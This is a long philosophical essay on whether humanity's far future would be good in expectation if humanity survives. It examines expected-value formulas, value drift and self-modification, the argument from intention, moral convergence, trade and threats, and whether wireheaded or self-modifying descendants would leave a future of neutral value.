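# Whether the Future Is Good by Default: Self-Modification, Value Drift and Expected Value Given Survival

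## The question and the terms it needs

If humanity survives the next few centuries, its descendants could exist for millions of years and far outnumber everyone who has lived so far. Philosophers disagree about whether such a future would contain more good than bad. The disagreement matters in practice because some of them hold that preventing human extinction is among the most important things anyone can do, and they usually assume that the future will be good on balance if humanity survives.

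In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from the premises that an enormous number of people could exist in the long-run future and that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. These premises lead them towards strong longtermism, the claim that in many situations the most important feature of an action is its effect on the long-run future.

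*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint without peer review, collects three well-known calculations of this sort. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead put humanity's expected lifespan at 10 billion years and calculated that cutting extinction risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Nick Bostrom wrote in the same year that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used a lower estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people and calculated that the same reduction is worth a million lives. Only Greaves and MacAskill state the premise that these calculations need, that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare". Neither Beckstead's count of years nor Bostrom's count of lives measures how well those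 lives go. None of the three calculations includes animals or any other non-human beings who can fare well or badly.

Extinction would also be a disaster for the people alive at the time. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that it would cause 7.6 billion premature deaths, which is a vast harm even on the view that adding happy people to the world has no value. The dispute is about the value of the future that extinction would prevent.

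### The survival formula

The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, though no holder of the ticket ever receives £5. Value given survival is an average of the same kind over a narrower range: it covers only the futures in which humanity or its descendants do not go extinct soon. The world without those descendants is the baseline. Put together:

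expected value = P(survival) × value given survival + P(extinction) × value of the baseline

Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a good future worth 30 or a bad one worth −10. The expected value given survival is then 10. Suppose also the chance of survival is 80% and the world without us would be slightly bad, at −2. The overall expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6.

If a precaution raises the chance of survival to 81% and changes nothing else, the expected value becomes 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × (−2) = 7.72, a gain of 0.12. That gain is one hundredth of 12, the gap between value given survival and the baseline, and the precaution's worth depends only on this gap. If value given survival were 0, the precaution would still do a little good (0.02) with the baseline at −2, but it would do harm if the baseline were +3.

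Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use gambles to define numerical values for whole futures. On their definition, the best kind of future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best kind and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. This definition works only for moral views that can rank every pair of gambles, and some reasonable views cannot.

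Their essay belongs to *Better Futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a shorter formula. In this formula, the value of a future is how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that began on Earth, and total extinction has a value of 0. The extinction term therefore drops out, and expected value is roughly the probability of surviving this century multiplied by value given survival. Measured from this baseline, the 10 in the example above becomes 12, the −2 becomes 0, and the expected value becomes 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. This adds 2 to every figure without changing which choice is best. Forethought explicitly assumes that value given survival is positive, so raising the chance of survival is better than lowering it.

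### Where zero lies

We need a natural zero to say that the future is *good*, but not to choose between survival and extinction, because adding or subtracting the same amount from the value of every outcome doesn't change the decision.

A life has zero value if it is no better and no worse, for whoever lives it, than no life at all. A world has zero value if nobody in it can fare well or badly, or if the good and the bad in it cancel out. A neutral future is one in which descendants survive but what they do and experience has roughly zero value. They might feel almost nothing, or spend a galaxy's resources on a pursuit that is neither good nor bad for anyone.

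Moral theories differ on where the zero point of value lies. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so every life with positive wellbeing adds value. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing in each life above some positive threshold, and subtract the shortfall of any life below it. A future full of happy but very short-lived beings is good on the total view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that it might have negative value on a critical-level view.

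The *Better Futures* scale makes it easy to confuse a future that falls far below the best with one that is neutral. Forethought measures futures as shares of a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and counts an outcome as "near-0" if it lies within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A future could score that low and still hold a great deal of happiness. The same worry comes up in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Our own world without any harm or pain might reach only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but it would be a mistake to think of it as barren.

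The baseline doesn't have to be zero either. Human extinction could leave most other animals alive, and if wild animals can suffer and enjoy things, the value of the world without us could be above or below zero, depending on how their lives go. Another species or aliens might also build a civilisation where ours would have been, which Forethought thinks is at least about as likely as not.

### Two meanings of "by default"

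Writers on the subject often ask what the future will be like "by default", and they mean two things by it.

"By default" sometimes describes a future that nobody steers. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many futures would come near the best if people made no serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes overall. They later relax this assumption a little, allowing as much of that effort as there is today. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* uses the stricter reading, in which "by default" means without some future beings trying hard to find out what is best and act on it.

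At other times "by default" means that nobody makes a *special* effort beyond what people will do anyway. People will still work towards what they want, and some will want to do good. MacAskill (2025) uses the phrase this way in *Introducing Better Futures*. He thinks a flourishing future is unlikely by default, partly because it is a narrow target and partly because future people are unlikely to home in on it. The second reason makes sense only if the default includes those people's efforts.

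Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses an analogy that shows how much the two readings can differ. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, so there would be no aeroplanes if nobody had tried to build them. But people wanted to fly, and aeroplanes are now common. A good future could likewise be rare among possible futures and still be the one people bring about. This could happen through moral convergence, the tendency (if there is one) of reflective agents to arrive at the same moral views.

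Someone who has to choose between preventing extinction and improving the future wants to know what will happen if nobody makes a special effort to improve it. "Good by default" therefore means having positive value, given survival, without special efforts to steer the future. The ordinary efforts of future people count as part of the default. A future could be good by default and have only a tenth of the value of the best feasible one, whereas *Better Futures* mostly asks whether a future will reach at least half. MacAskill says the series is generally about making good futures better and mostly leaves aside how to avoid net-negative ones.

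### How aims change, and how they stay fixed

Much of the disagreement is about whether descendants will go on caring about the things people care about now.

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change of its own mind, including what it wants. People already do this clumsily. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists methods such as changing one's social circle or media, meditating, and taking drugs. A man who stops seeing his drinking companions so that he will want alcohol less is modifying himself. Forethought expects people eventually to choose their beliefs and preferences with precision. The clearest case is digital people, minds that run as software, because their preferences would be stored in code that someone could edit.

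Value drift is change over time in what an agent, a lineage or a society ultimately cares about, and it can happen without anyone choosing it. A student who spends every evening on a political cause may find at fifty that she cares mostly about her family and her garden. Self-modification can cause drift, but it can also stop it if the agent chooses to make a present conviction unshakeable.

An endorsed change is a change of values that the agent would approve of beforehand, on reflection and with full information. For example, a couple may want a child partly because they know it will change what matters to them. The student of twenty might have been appalled by the woman she became at fifty, in which case her drift was not an endorsed change, however content she is with it now. Approval after the fact proves little, since the agent then judges by the new values; Moorhouse and MacAskill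 point out that people could engineer their preferences to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. People can also disagree about what counts as proper reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz remark in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that some people would first want to become far cleverer and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would want to learn more facts but otherwise keep their current moral intuitions.

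Goal preservation means keeping ultimate aims fixed through growth, copying and self-modification. For example, an emigrant fears that life in a secular city will weaken her faith, so she takes a flat next to a church and joins the choir. She is trying to preserve a goal while her surroundings change.

Value lock-in is a condition of a whole society. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it strictly, as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use a looser definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do). They say lock-in has happened once powerful actors hold only a small subset of the values they might earlier have come to hold, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Forethought points out that this definition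 has the advantage of covering rulers who could change their minds but never will. A charitable trust is a small-scale example when its founder is dead and the deed forbids the trustees to alter its purpose. Lock-in can fix badly chosen values in place, but humane values and liberal democracy might need some of the same stability to last.

All of these terms concern ultimate aims, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Changing one's mind about how to reach those aims is not value drift. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. If one of them reads the evidence and switches sides, his values have not changed. Other cases are harder to sort because a change of belief and a change of values can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a woman who has devoted herself to helping the poor comes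 to believe that something else would do more good, and switches to that. Her values have changed if helping the poor was itself her aim, but not if she was always trying to do whatever is best and only changed her belief about what that is.

### Positive, negative and neutral

People have given three kinds of answer to the main question. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hold that the expected value of a future in which our descendants settle space is positive from many points of view. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied with reasons why preventing extinction could have negative expected value. The third, neutral answer is that value given survival is close to zero. People can reach it by thinking that descendants who can rewrite their own minds will end up pursuing things that are neither good nor bad, or by starting from our ignorance about the far future.

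These two routes lead to different claims, because a future can be *probably neutral* without being *neutral in expectation*. If self-modifying descendants produce a future worth 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and a future worth 1,000 in the remaining case, value given survival is 10. If the remaining case is worth −1,000 instead, value given survival is −10.

The expected value can also be zero when hardly any possible future is neutral. *Axiological Cluelessness* considers someone with no information about whether life thousands or millions of years from now will be good or bad. Under the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour either side, this person gives good and bad futures a 50% chance each. Even odds alone don't make the average zero, because the good futures might be better than the bad ones are bad. The preprint also assumes that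 the possible values are distributed symmetrically around zero, which reduces an expected value of 10<sup>28</sup> or more to zero. It compares this to a coin flip that pays a billion dollars on heads and costs a billion on tails. The flip is worth zero on average, but the player ends up either very rich or ruined.

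## The case that agents who get what they want make the future good

The coin-flip comparison holds only if we have no reason to expect good futures more than bad ones. According to the argument from intention, we do have a reason, because people often try to bring about good things and seldom try to bring about bad things for their own sake. If our descendants are like us in this respect and become much better at getting what they want, the future should contain more good than bad.

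### The argument in steps

Brauner and Grosse-Holz work out the argument in detail. In outline:

1. Future agents will have far more powerful tools than we have, and will use them to shape the world to their preferences.
2. A considerable share of those preferences will be about the wider world, including how others fare.
3. These wider preferences will probably match what we would want on reflection, or else concern things we are neutral about. They will rarely be the opposite of ours.
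4. Agents who aim at something produce much more of it than agents who produce it by accident.
5. So futures whose agents share our values will be very good, while most other futures will be much closer to zero. Value given survival is therefore positive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call a preference "other-regarding" if the agent would hold it even when the outcome never affects her. For example, parents want their children to be happy even if they will never know about it. Such preferences can also be vicious. A soldier who hates the enemy so much that he wants them to suffer even if he gains nothing has an other-regarding preference, whereas wanting them dead so that his side can take their land is self-regarding. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the worry that competition will eliminate altruistic preferences, and conclude that a considerable share will probably survive.

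They then place future agents' preferences on a spectrum. "Parallel" preferences, at one end, agree exactly with what we would want on reflection. "Anti-parallel" preferences, at the other end, put value exactly where we see disvalue. "Orthogonal" preferences, in the middle, are for things we regard as neutral. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might well destroy us for raw material, but it would have no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips.

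Parallel preferences should be more common than anti-parallel ones. If future agents care about moral reflection, they will be able to do it under better conditions than ours. They will probably be cleverer and know more, and they might have machines that let them sample other beings' experiences. If they don't care about reflection, their values may drift at random, but the range of possible preferences is so vast that a random one will almost certainly be unrelated to ours. For example, if we would conclude on reflection that a certain class of beings ought to be free, future agents might easily ignore those beings, but they are much less likely to specifically want to keep them unfree.

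Some people today have cruel preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such people are a minority, because most people would like humans and animals to be happy if it required no sacrifice, and because societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. They admit this is hard to quantify.

The fourth step matters because our descendants might create huge numbers of minds as tools, such as sentient robots or simulated characters. A mind built for a task will have whatever feelings make it good at the task, while one built to be happy could have much more intense feelings for the same energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that experience is very intense. Brauner and Grosse-Holz infer that minds designed for happiness or misery might be orders of magnitude more efficient at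 producing those feelings. If so, the happiness and suffering our descendants create deliberately would matter more than what their tools feel as a side effect.

Some invented numbers show how the expectation can be positive even if most agents are indifferent to our values. Suppose future agents share our values in 10% of futures, are indifferent to them in 89%, and are hostile to them in 1%. A future with shared values is worth 100, a hostile one is worth −100, and an indifferent one is worth −2 because its agents harm some beings by accident. Value given survival is then:

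0.10 × 100 + 0.89 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−100) = 7.22

The average is good even though nine out of ten of these futures are bad. It would turn negative if the accidental harm exceeded about 10 per indifferent future, or if a hostile future were worth −1,000. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that value given survival is positive on most moral views that care about welfare, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

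### Lazy people and rare sadists

The argument therefore works only if accidental harm stays small. West (2017), in *An argument for why the future may be good*, gives a reason to expect this. He used to believe that the future would probably be bad, mainly because of farming. The United States, with about 320 million people, kills about ten billion farmed land animals a year, and technology has made their lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside some of the time so that the birds got enough vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep chickens indoors for their whole lives.

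An acquaintance changed West's mind by pointing out that people want cheap food that tastes good, not suffering chickens, and that the easiest way to get such food happens to be cruel. If people are lazy rather than evil, the question is whether the lazy solutions of the future will be cruel too, and West thinks most won't be. Cars and trucks replaced the horses and mules that people used to beat. Growing meat without a conscious animal may become cheaper than raising one, and a machine with no feelings may become better at harvesting cocoa than an enslaved worker. Some people also pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, but no sizeable group pays extra to have slavery involved.

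This argument holds only if consciousness is rarely useful. One reader replied to West that someone who wants a realistic historical role-playing game might find it easiest to fill the game with conscious characters. If even a tiny share of a spacefaring civilisation's computers ran such games, the characters could suffer on an enormous scale.

West also moves from the claim that the future will contain less suffering to the claim that it will be good. A future without suffering could also lack happiness, which would make it neutral. His conclusion requires that people want good things as well as wanting to avoid unnecessary cruelty.

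In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that it is easy to explain why good things happen, because people use their resources to get what they want for themselves, their families and sometimes strangers. Someone buys ice cream because she likes ice cream. Bad things are usually side effects of something else. Patients don't have painful operations for the sake of the pain, and few people set out to damage the environment. He thinks the worst possible future, "anti-eutopia", would be more bad than the best possible future, "eutopia", would be good. But he also thinks anti-eutopia is much less likely, because it is hard to see why anyone would put that much effort into making everything terrible. *Is the future good in expectation?*, by trish, summarises a podcast interview in which he relied on the same asymmetry, that some altruists systematically pursue what is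 good but very few sadists systematically pursue what is bad.

This comparison leaves out the outcomes between the two extremes, and MacAskill presents it only as a way of making some progress on the question. In the numerical example, the extremes contribute 10 and −1, but 89% of the probability lies between them. Those middle outcomes might be quite bad if our descendants spread wild animals to other planets. Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, because one serious injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them as much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that digital minds could be designed without this asymmetry.

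### Harm that nobody wants, and harm that some people do

Factory farming is the main evidence that people can cause vast harm without malice. Someone in 1921 might have correctly predicted that people would become more tolerant and humane in many ways over the next century, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that they would cause less suffering. According to Forethought, factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year worldwide. Artificial minds would be even stranger to us than chickens are, so we may find it even harder to feel for them.

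People with kind intentions can also do harm. Those who love wilderness might fill other planets with wild animals and unintentionally cause a great deal of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a similar present-day example. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, and some animal advocates want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Neither group opposes the other's ultimate aim, but they are likely to disagree about whether to save a habitat, so orthogonal preferences can lead to directly opposed actions.

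Another objection is that good lives are harder to produce than bad ones. Many people think that a really good life needs several things together, perhaps happiness, freedom, friendship and contact with reality, and that losing any one of them spoils it. A world containing only intense, mindless pleasure might be good but would hardly be wonderful, while a world containing only intense pain would be terrible. If that is right, indifferent agents are more likely to create something awful by accident than something excellent, and even well-meaning agents might need far more resources to create a good life than careless ones need to create a bad one. The objection is much weaker if happiness is the only good.

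The claim that people seldom want bad things may also be too generous. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* points out that many societies admired men for how many people they had conquered. A conqueror could prove his success by forcing someone to act against her will. Milder desires of this kind are still common. People want positional goods such as high social rank, which they can only have if others have less. People with such values partly want others to be worse off.

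Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that people today cause suffering mostly through indifference or laziness. Even if they are right about most people, the future depends on those who hold power. The preferences of very many people now jointly steer society, and the result tends to be more moderate than what a random individual would want. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* warns that AI could allow a single sociopath to decide instead. The ruler would not be a random individual either, since narcissists seem to be more attracted to power than other people. The 1% chance of a hostile future in the numerical example is a guess about who ends up in charge, so surveys of ordinary people's kindness can't settle it.

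### Getting what other people want you to want

The argument also assumes that people with better tools will get what they want. But companies and political parties are getting better tools too, and they often use them to influence what people do. A father who wants to spend his evenings with his children may spend them on his phone because a company has designed an app to keep him there. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* lists persuasion, marketing, addiction and tribal loyalty among the things that separate people's actions from their "true" values. If this happens often enough, the world will come to reflect the competition between organisations for money and influence rather than anyone's idea of a good future.

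AI could make manipulation more personal and effective. It could also help people find and understand information, improve their education, and give them more control over what they see. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that economic and political institutions can already keep individuals from getting what they want, but they expect future agents to have better ways of settling disagreements and reaching compromises. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering whom they quote, is more doubtful. He thinks humane values have only a little control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

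If this objection is right, good futures are less likely, but hostile ones are not much more likely. A company that competes for attention does not aim to make people miserable. If organisations like this shaped the far future, most of what they did would probably be neither good nor bad in itself, and the harm would come from side effects.

### Will reflection lead people to the same values?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly rely on reflection to bring future agents' values closer to ours. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought asks how far this process is likely to go and whether the future will be mostly great, which is a higher bar than good by default. For moral convergence to produce such a future, most people with power would have to form an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it. They would have to care about doing whatever is best, and be willing to drop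 a favourite cause if they learned that something else was better.

People already agree about a lot, but Forethought thinks this is weak evidence that they will go on agreeing. Almost everyone wants health and wealth, because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, which differs from person to person. Someone who cares only about pleasure might eventually choose a state of undifferentiated bliss in which she has hardly any preferences left, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences would see as a disaster. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Forethought thinks humanity is at a similarly early stage of its moral reflection, so people's views could still diverge widely.

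Another hopeful argument is that people who care even slightly about doing good might give away almost everything once they are rich enough, because a very rich person gains little from a tenth house, while a tenth hospital may save as many lives as the ninth did. Forethought agrees that most resources will go towards whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, but those desires need not be altruistic. For example, someone might want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items. Billionaires' giving today doesn't lend the argument much support either. They have about $16 trillion between them, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income.

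Forethought's main argument depends on what morality is. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, clever people with excellent advisers may all come to hold the same moral beliefs. But the truth might strike most of them as alien or very demanding, and they would still have to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right automatically gives you some motivation to do it. If it does, people who prefer their current lives can avoid finding out what is right, and if it doesn't, they can find out and carry on as before.

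Anti-realists believe there are no such facts. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, particularly the version in which the best outcome, from your point of view, is the one you would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. Motivation is then less of a problem, because morality stays closer to what you already want. But nothing leads different people to the same answer. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They may also have reflected differently, for example if one trusted her intuitions and the other preferred simple theories.

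So reflection may lead people to agree about what is good without caring about it, if there are moral facts, or to care about different things, if there are none. This is a good reason to doubt that reflection alone will produce a mostly great future, but a weaker reason to doubt that the future will be good by default. People who disagree about the ideal kind of happiness could still fill their galaxies with happy people, and most of us would call that good. The doubt is stronger if our own idea of the good is very specific, because we would then see little value in other people's utopias. In the numerical example, some of the 10% of futures with shared values would move into the indifferent group, but failed convergence gives no reason to expect more hostile futures.

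### Trade between people who disagree

People who never agree can still make deals. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could end up with most of the coins because few of their owners want them as badly as he does. A small group with an unusual moral view could make similar deals. If most people don't care how anyone treats digital minds, a minority who do care could pay them to treat those minds well, provided this is cheap.

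The gains could be very large when groups want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and don't mind where it is. The majority could keep our galaxy and leave all other accessible galaxies to the utilitarians. Each group would have a future close to the best it could imagine. Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

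So a good outcome doesn't require most people to hold the right moral view. Forethought considers cases where the people who hold it have as little as a millionth of all power. It regards trade of this kind as the most likely route to a mostly great future. Advanced AI could help by finding deals humans would overlook and enforcing contracts nobody could break.

Trade achieves less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie would probably do better by trading with Claudia than with Bob, although she and Bob seem to have more in common. Similarly, two groups that both want every last galaxy for their own specific purposes have little to offer each other. The share of resources that the right view controls before trading then matters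 a great deal. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited appetites as in the general population.

There are also political obstacles. If a handful of people hold all the power, there may be nobody among them who holds the right view. If majority vote settles every decision, the majority can ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously. Even rational parties sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all, for instance because each holds out for a larger share.

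### Threats

The differences that make trade possible also make extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Both parties to a fair trade are glad to have met, but Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

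Threats are a serious problem for the argument from intention because they can lead people without sadistic values to do what sadists would do. Alice has orthogonal preferences, but if Bob refuses and she carries out her threat, she deliberately produces what he thinks is bad. She might design minds to suffer as much as possible, since a worse threat gives her more power over him. The fact that people rarely want suffering for its own sake therefore doesn't show that they will rarely aim at it.

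A small number of executed threats could cancel the gains from a lot of trade. Suppose a civilisation uses 98% of its resources to create good things and 2% to carry out threats. If resources spent on threats produce 50 times as much harm as the same resources would produce good, the harm will slightly outweigh the good. Many moral views also give bad things more weight than good ones. Other views total the good and the bad in a future separately, with an upper limit on how much the good can count and a lower limit on how much the bad can. Forethought thinks that a vast civilisation with executed threats would probably reach both limits. If the lower limit is at least as far from zero as the upper one, the overall value of that future would be zero or negative.

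Threats do harm even when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do. It is also not obvious that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented this.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use up few resources, because uncooperative behaviour leaves everyone worse off. Forethought is more worried and says threats could make some of these futures worse than extinction, though it admits it has not studied them in depth. Little public research on threats exists, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. Neither side has evidence about how often advanced civilisations would carry out threats, so the harm could be negligible or large enough to make the whole estimate negative.

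### Do people want better values?

A comment by steven0461 on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* takes a more optimistic view. It argues that most of what we think of as bad values comes from mistakes in reasoning about the world or moral philosophy, which we can expect future reflection to correct. Many conflicts of values would then turn out to be disagreements only about consequences, like the dispute over euthanasia. On this view, people with terrible opinions are much less like paperclip maximisers than they seem.

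Another commenter replied that people often make these mistakes because false beliefs help them gain status in their group, and that they protect their values from anything that might change them. In the past, many people tried to make their convictions permanent by going to church constantly and refusing to talk to sceptics, and others admired them for it. If AI makes it possible to make a belief permanent, people might compete to show their loyalty by asking their AI systems to do it. An AI that does whatever its user wants would help them, and the result would be value lock-in around beliefs that could never have survived an honest examination.

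Forethought observes that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme rather than whether its aims are mistaken. People may use much cleverer advisers in the same way. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject open-ended moral reflection, assume it would hardly change their views, or find the person they would become undesirably alien.

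Other commenters asked what makes a value a mistake. If cruelty rests on an objective error, it is unclear why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't discover the same error and stop making paperclips. If it doesn't, the optimist needs another way to distinguish mistakes from real differences in values. One commenter added that people may also hold many of their good values by mistake, in which case reflection could remove those too.

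The optimistic view is most convincing when a disagreement depends on facts that the people involved want to know. But if people protect their mistakes from correction, better reasoning tools would help them defend their existing values, including the bad ones, and the argument from intention would have to rely on the values people already have.

### Wanting something we can recognise as good

Every version of the argument assumes that future agents will still want something we can recognise as good. West assumes they will prefer kindness when it requires little sacrifice, and MacAskill assumes they will go on wanting pleasant things for themselves and others. Trade can help a moral view only if somebody still holds it.

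The historical evidence for this assumption comes from people with essentially the same kind of brain. Throughout recorded history, they have helped their friends, cooperated with strangers and tried to improve their communities. Descendants who can redesign their brains might not keep the parts that make them care about each other. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that values could drift especially far and fast in digital minds, which would lack the physical brain structure that holds human cultures together. They expect such drift to produce orthogonal preferences.

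People's values could change beyond recognition without anyone choosing that outcome. People might edit their minds to feel less fear and anger, and the change might also make them a little more impulsive. They would then worry less about consequences when deciding on the next edit, and might make bigger changes than their parents would have dared. After thousands of rounds, their descendants could want things that no one at the start would have understood.

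The argument from intention depends heavily on how many futures avoid this drift. Suppose drift reduced the share of futures with values like ours from 10% to 0.1%, and the share of hostile futures from 1% to 0.01%. If agents in all other futures did neither good nor harm, value given survival in the numerical example would fall from 7.22 to 0.09.

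## The case that self-modifying descendants leave a future of no value

The fall from 7.22 to 0.09 in the last example illustrates the neutrality argument. According to this argument, nearly all descendants who can rewrite their own minds will come to want things that are neither good nor bad. Even if they got everything they wanted, the universe they left would be worth about as much as an empty one.

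### From wireheading to paperclips

Wireheading means producing satisfaction by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without doing the things that normally activate it. The standard example is a laboratory rat that keeps pressing a lever to send current through an electrode in its brain. Some effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, hope that our descendants will enjoy something similar on a much larger scale. They imagine galaxies full of computers running happy minds, or of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

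*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges these hopes by raising the possibility that engineered minds would have neither positive nor negative moral value. Critics usually worry instead that such minds might suffer.

The first difficulty is telling whether such a mind is happy. It may be so unlike us that we couldn't trust its answer, and it may have no brain chemicals to measure. A high score on its reward function, the rule by which the mind scores how well things are going, is also a doubtful sign of happiness. A paperclip maximiser has a reward function too, so by this test a universe full of paperclips would be blissful, and few people would call it wonderful. The post gives a simpler example of an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain", which doesn't do anybody any good when flicked to "pleasure".

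The writer concludes that satisfying reward functions is not enough to make a future good, and decides to value other beings' experiences to the extent that they resemble human ones. The writer also fears that selective pressures would make posthumans less like us and more like paperclippers, and that some of the technological leaps involved would be irreversible. These views weaken the case for preventing extinction but don't eliminate it, because the writer still values the lives of future human generations.

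The claim that value given survival is close to zero needs more than this. In full, the argument would run:

1. Our descendants will be able to change what satisfies them.
2. They will use this ability again and again, or competition will change them anyway.
3. Nothing will reliably keep the results close to what people value now.
4. Satisfying an arbitrary want is neither good nor bad.
5. So in nearly all futures with descendants, what they do and experience has roughly zero value.
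6. The remaining futures are too rare, or too evenly split between good and bad, to move the average far.
7. Value given survival is therefore close to zero.

The post defends the fourth premise. It also partly supports the second and third, though its argument relies on selection and irreversible technology rather than on posthumans choosing their own reward functions. The sixth premise is easy to overlook because neutral futures move an average toward zero without changing its sign.

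Choice could have the same effect as selection. A pianist who wants to play a difficult sonata can practise for ten years or, with the right technology, edit herself so that playing scales satisfies her just as much. Anyone who can edit their own wants can either get what they want or change the want, and changing it will often be easier. If scales can satisfy her, so can a single note, and then a number in her memory that always stands at its maximum. She may still enjoy this, as a wireheader in permanent bliss does, or she may have kept the number and lost the bliss, which would make her much closer to the switch.

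The pianist has a good reason to refuse, because she wants to play the sonata and not just feel satisfied. Many people are reluctant to alter traits they see as central to who they are. The post's writer avoids long-term use of mind-altering substances for this sort of reason, and thinks turning into Mike, an imaginary middle-aged farmer in Iowa, would be almost as bad as dying, even though Mike is happy. But the neutrality argument requires only a long series of small edits, not a sudden transformation.

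### Whose satisfaction counts

The fourth premise is doubtful if it rests only on alien experiences being unlike ours. A commenter on *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* imagined a species that had never known love or humour until somebody invented them. If its members valued only experiences like their own, they would see no value in the new feelings. The writer replied that a world without humour seemed acceptable, and that nobody could show these people to be objectively wrong.

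The commenter then asked about aliens who had never felt anything like our pain. By the same method, they would see nothing bad in torturing us. That conclusion is much harder to accept than a world without jokes. The writer also concedes that Americans who measured consciousness by similarity to themselves would rate a person in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American, though the difference would be tiny because humans are so alike.

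Similarity to humans is better as evidence that a creature has feelings than as an explanation of why its feelings matter. The commenter suggests we can be fairly confident that a rat enjoys brain stimulation, because the chemistry resembles that of a happy human and the rat acts as if it wants more. Where such evidence is lacking, a civilisation could hedge by devoting some of its matter to one kind of mind and some to another. The commenter accepts that a satisfied reward function can be worthless, but does not accept that experiences matter only when they are like ours.

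A future of strange minds may be neutral on one theory of what makes a life go well and wonderful on another. For this reason, Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, uses three separate moral perspectives to assess AIs that don't share human preferences. We can separate theories of wellbeing in a similar way. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Preference theorists think a life goes well when its owner gets what she wants. Pluralists value several things, perhaps pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

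| Descendants who | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Plural goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel constant bliss and do nothing else | Very good | Good if they want bliss | Slightly good |
| love making paperclips | Very good | Good | Better than nothing |
| feel nothing and achieve all their aims | Zero | Good if such aims count as wants | Zero or close to it |
| achieve their aims in constant pain | Very bad | Mixed | Bad |

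A hedonist has no reason to call alien minds neutral if they feel pleasure, whatever the source of that pleasure. For a hedonist, the neutrality argument works only if drift removes feeling altogether or leaves pleasure and pain in balance. Self-modification might even make the future better, because beings who can choose how they feel have an obvious reason to reduce their pain. But they might also remove all feeling if minds without it can do the same work with less energy.

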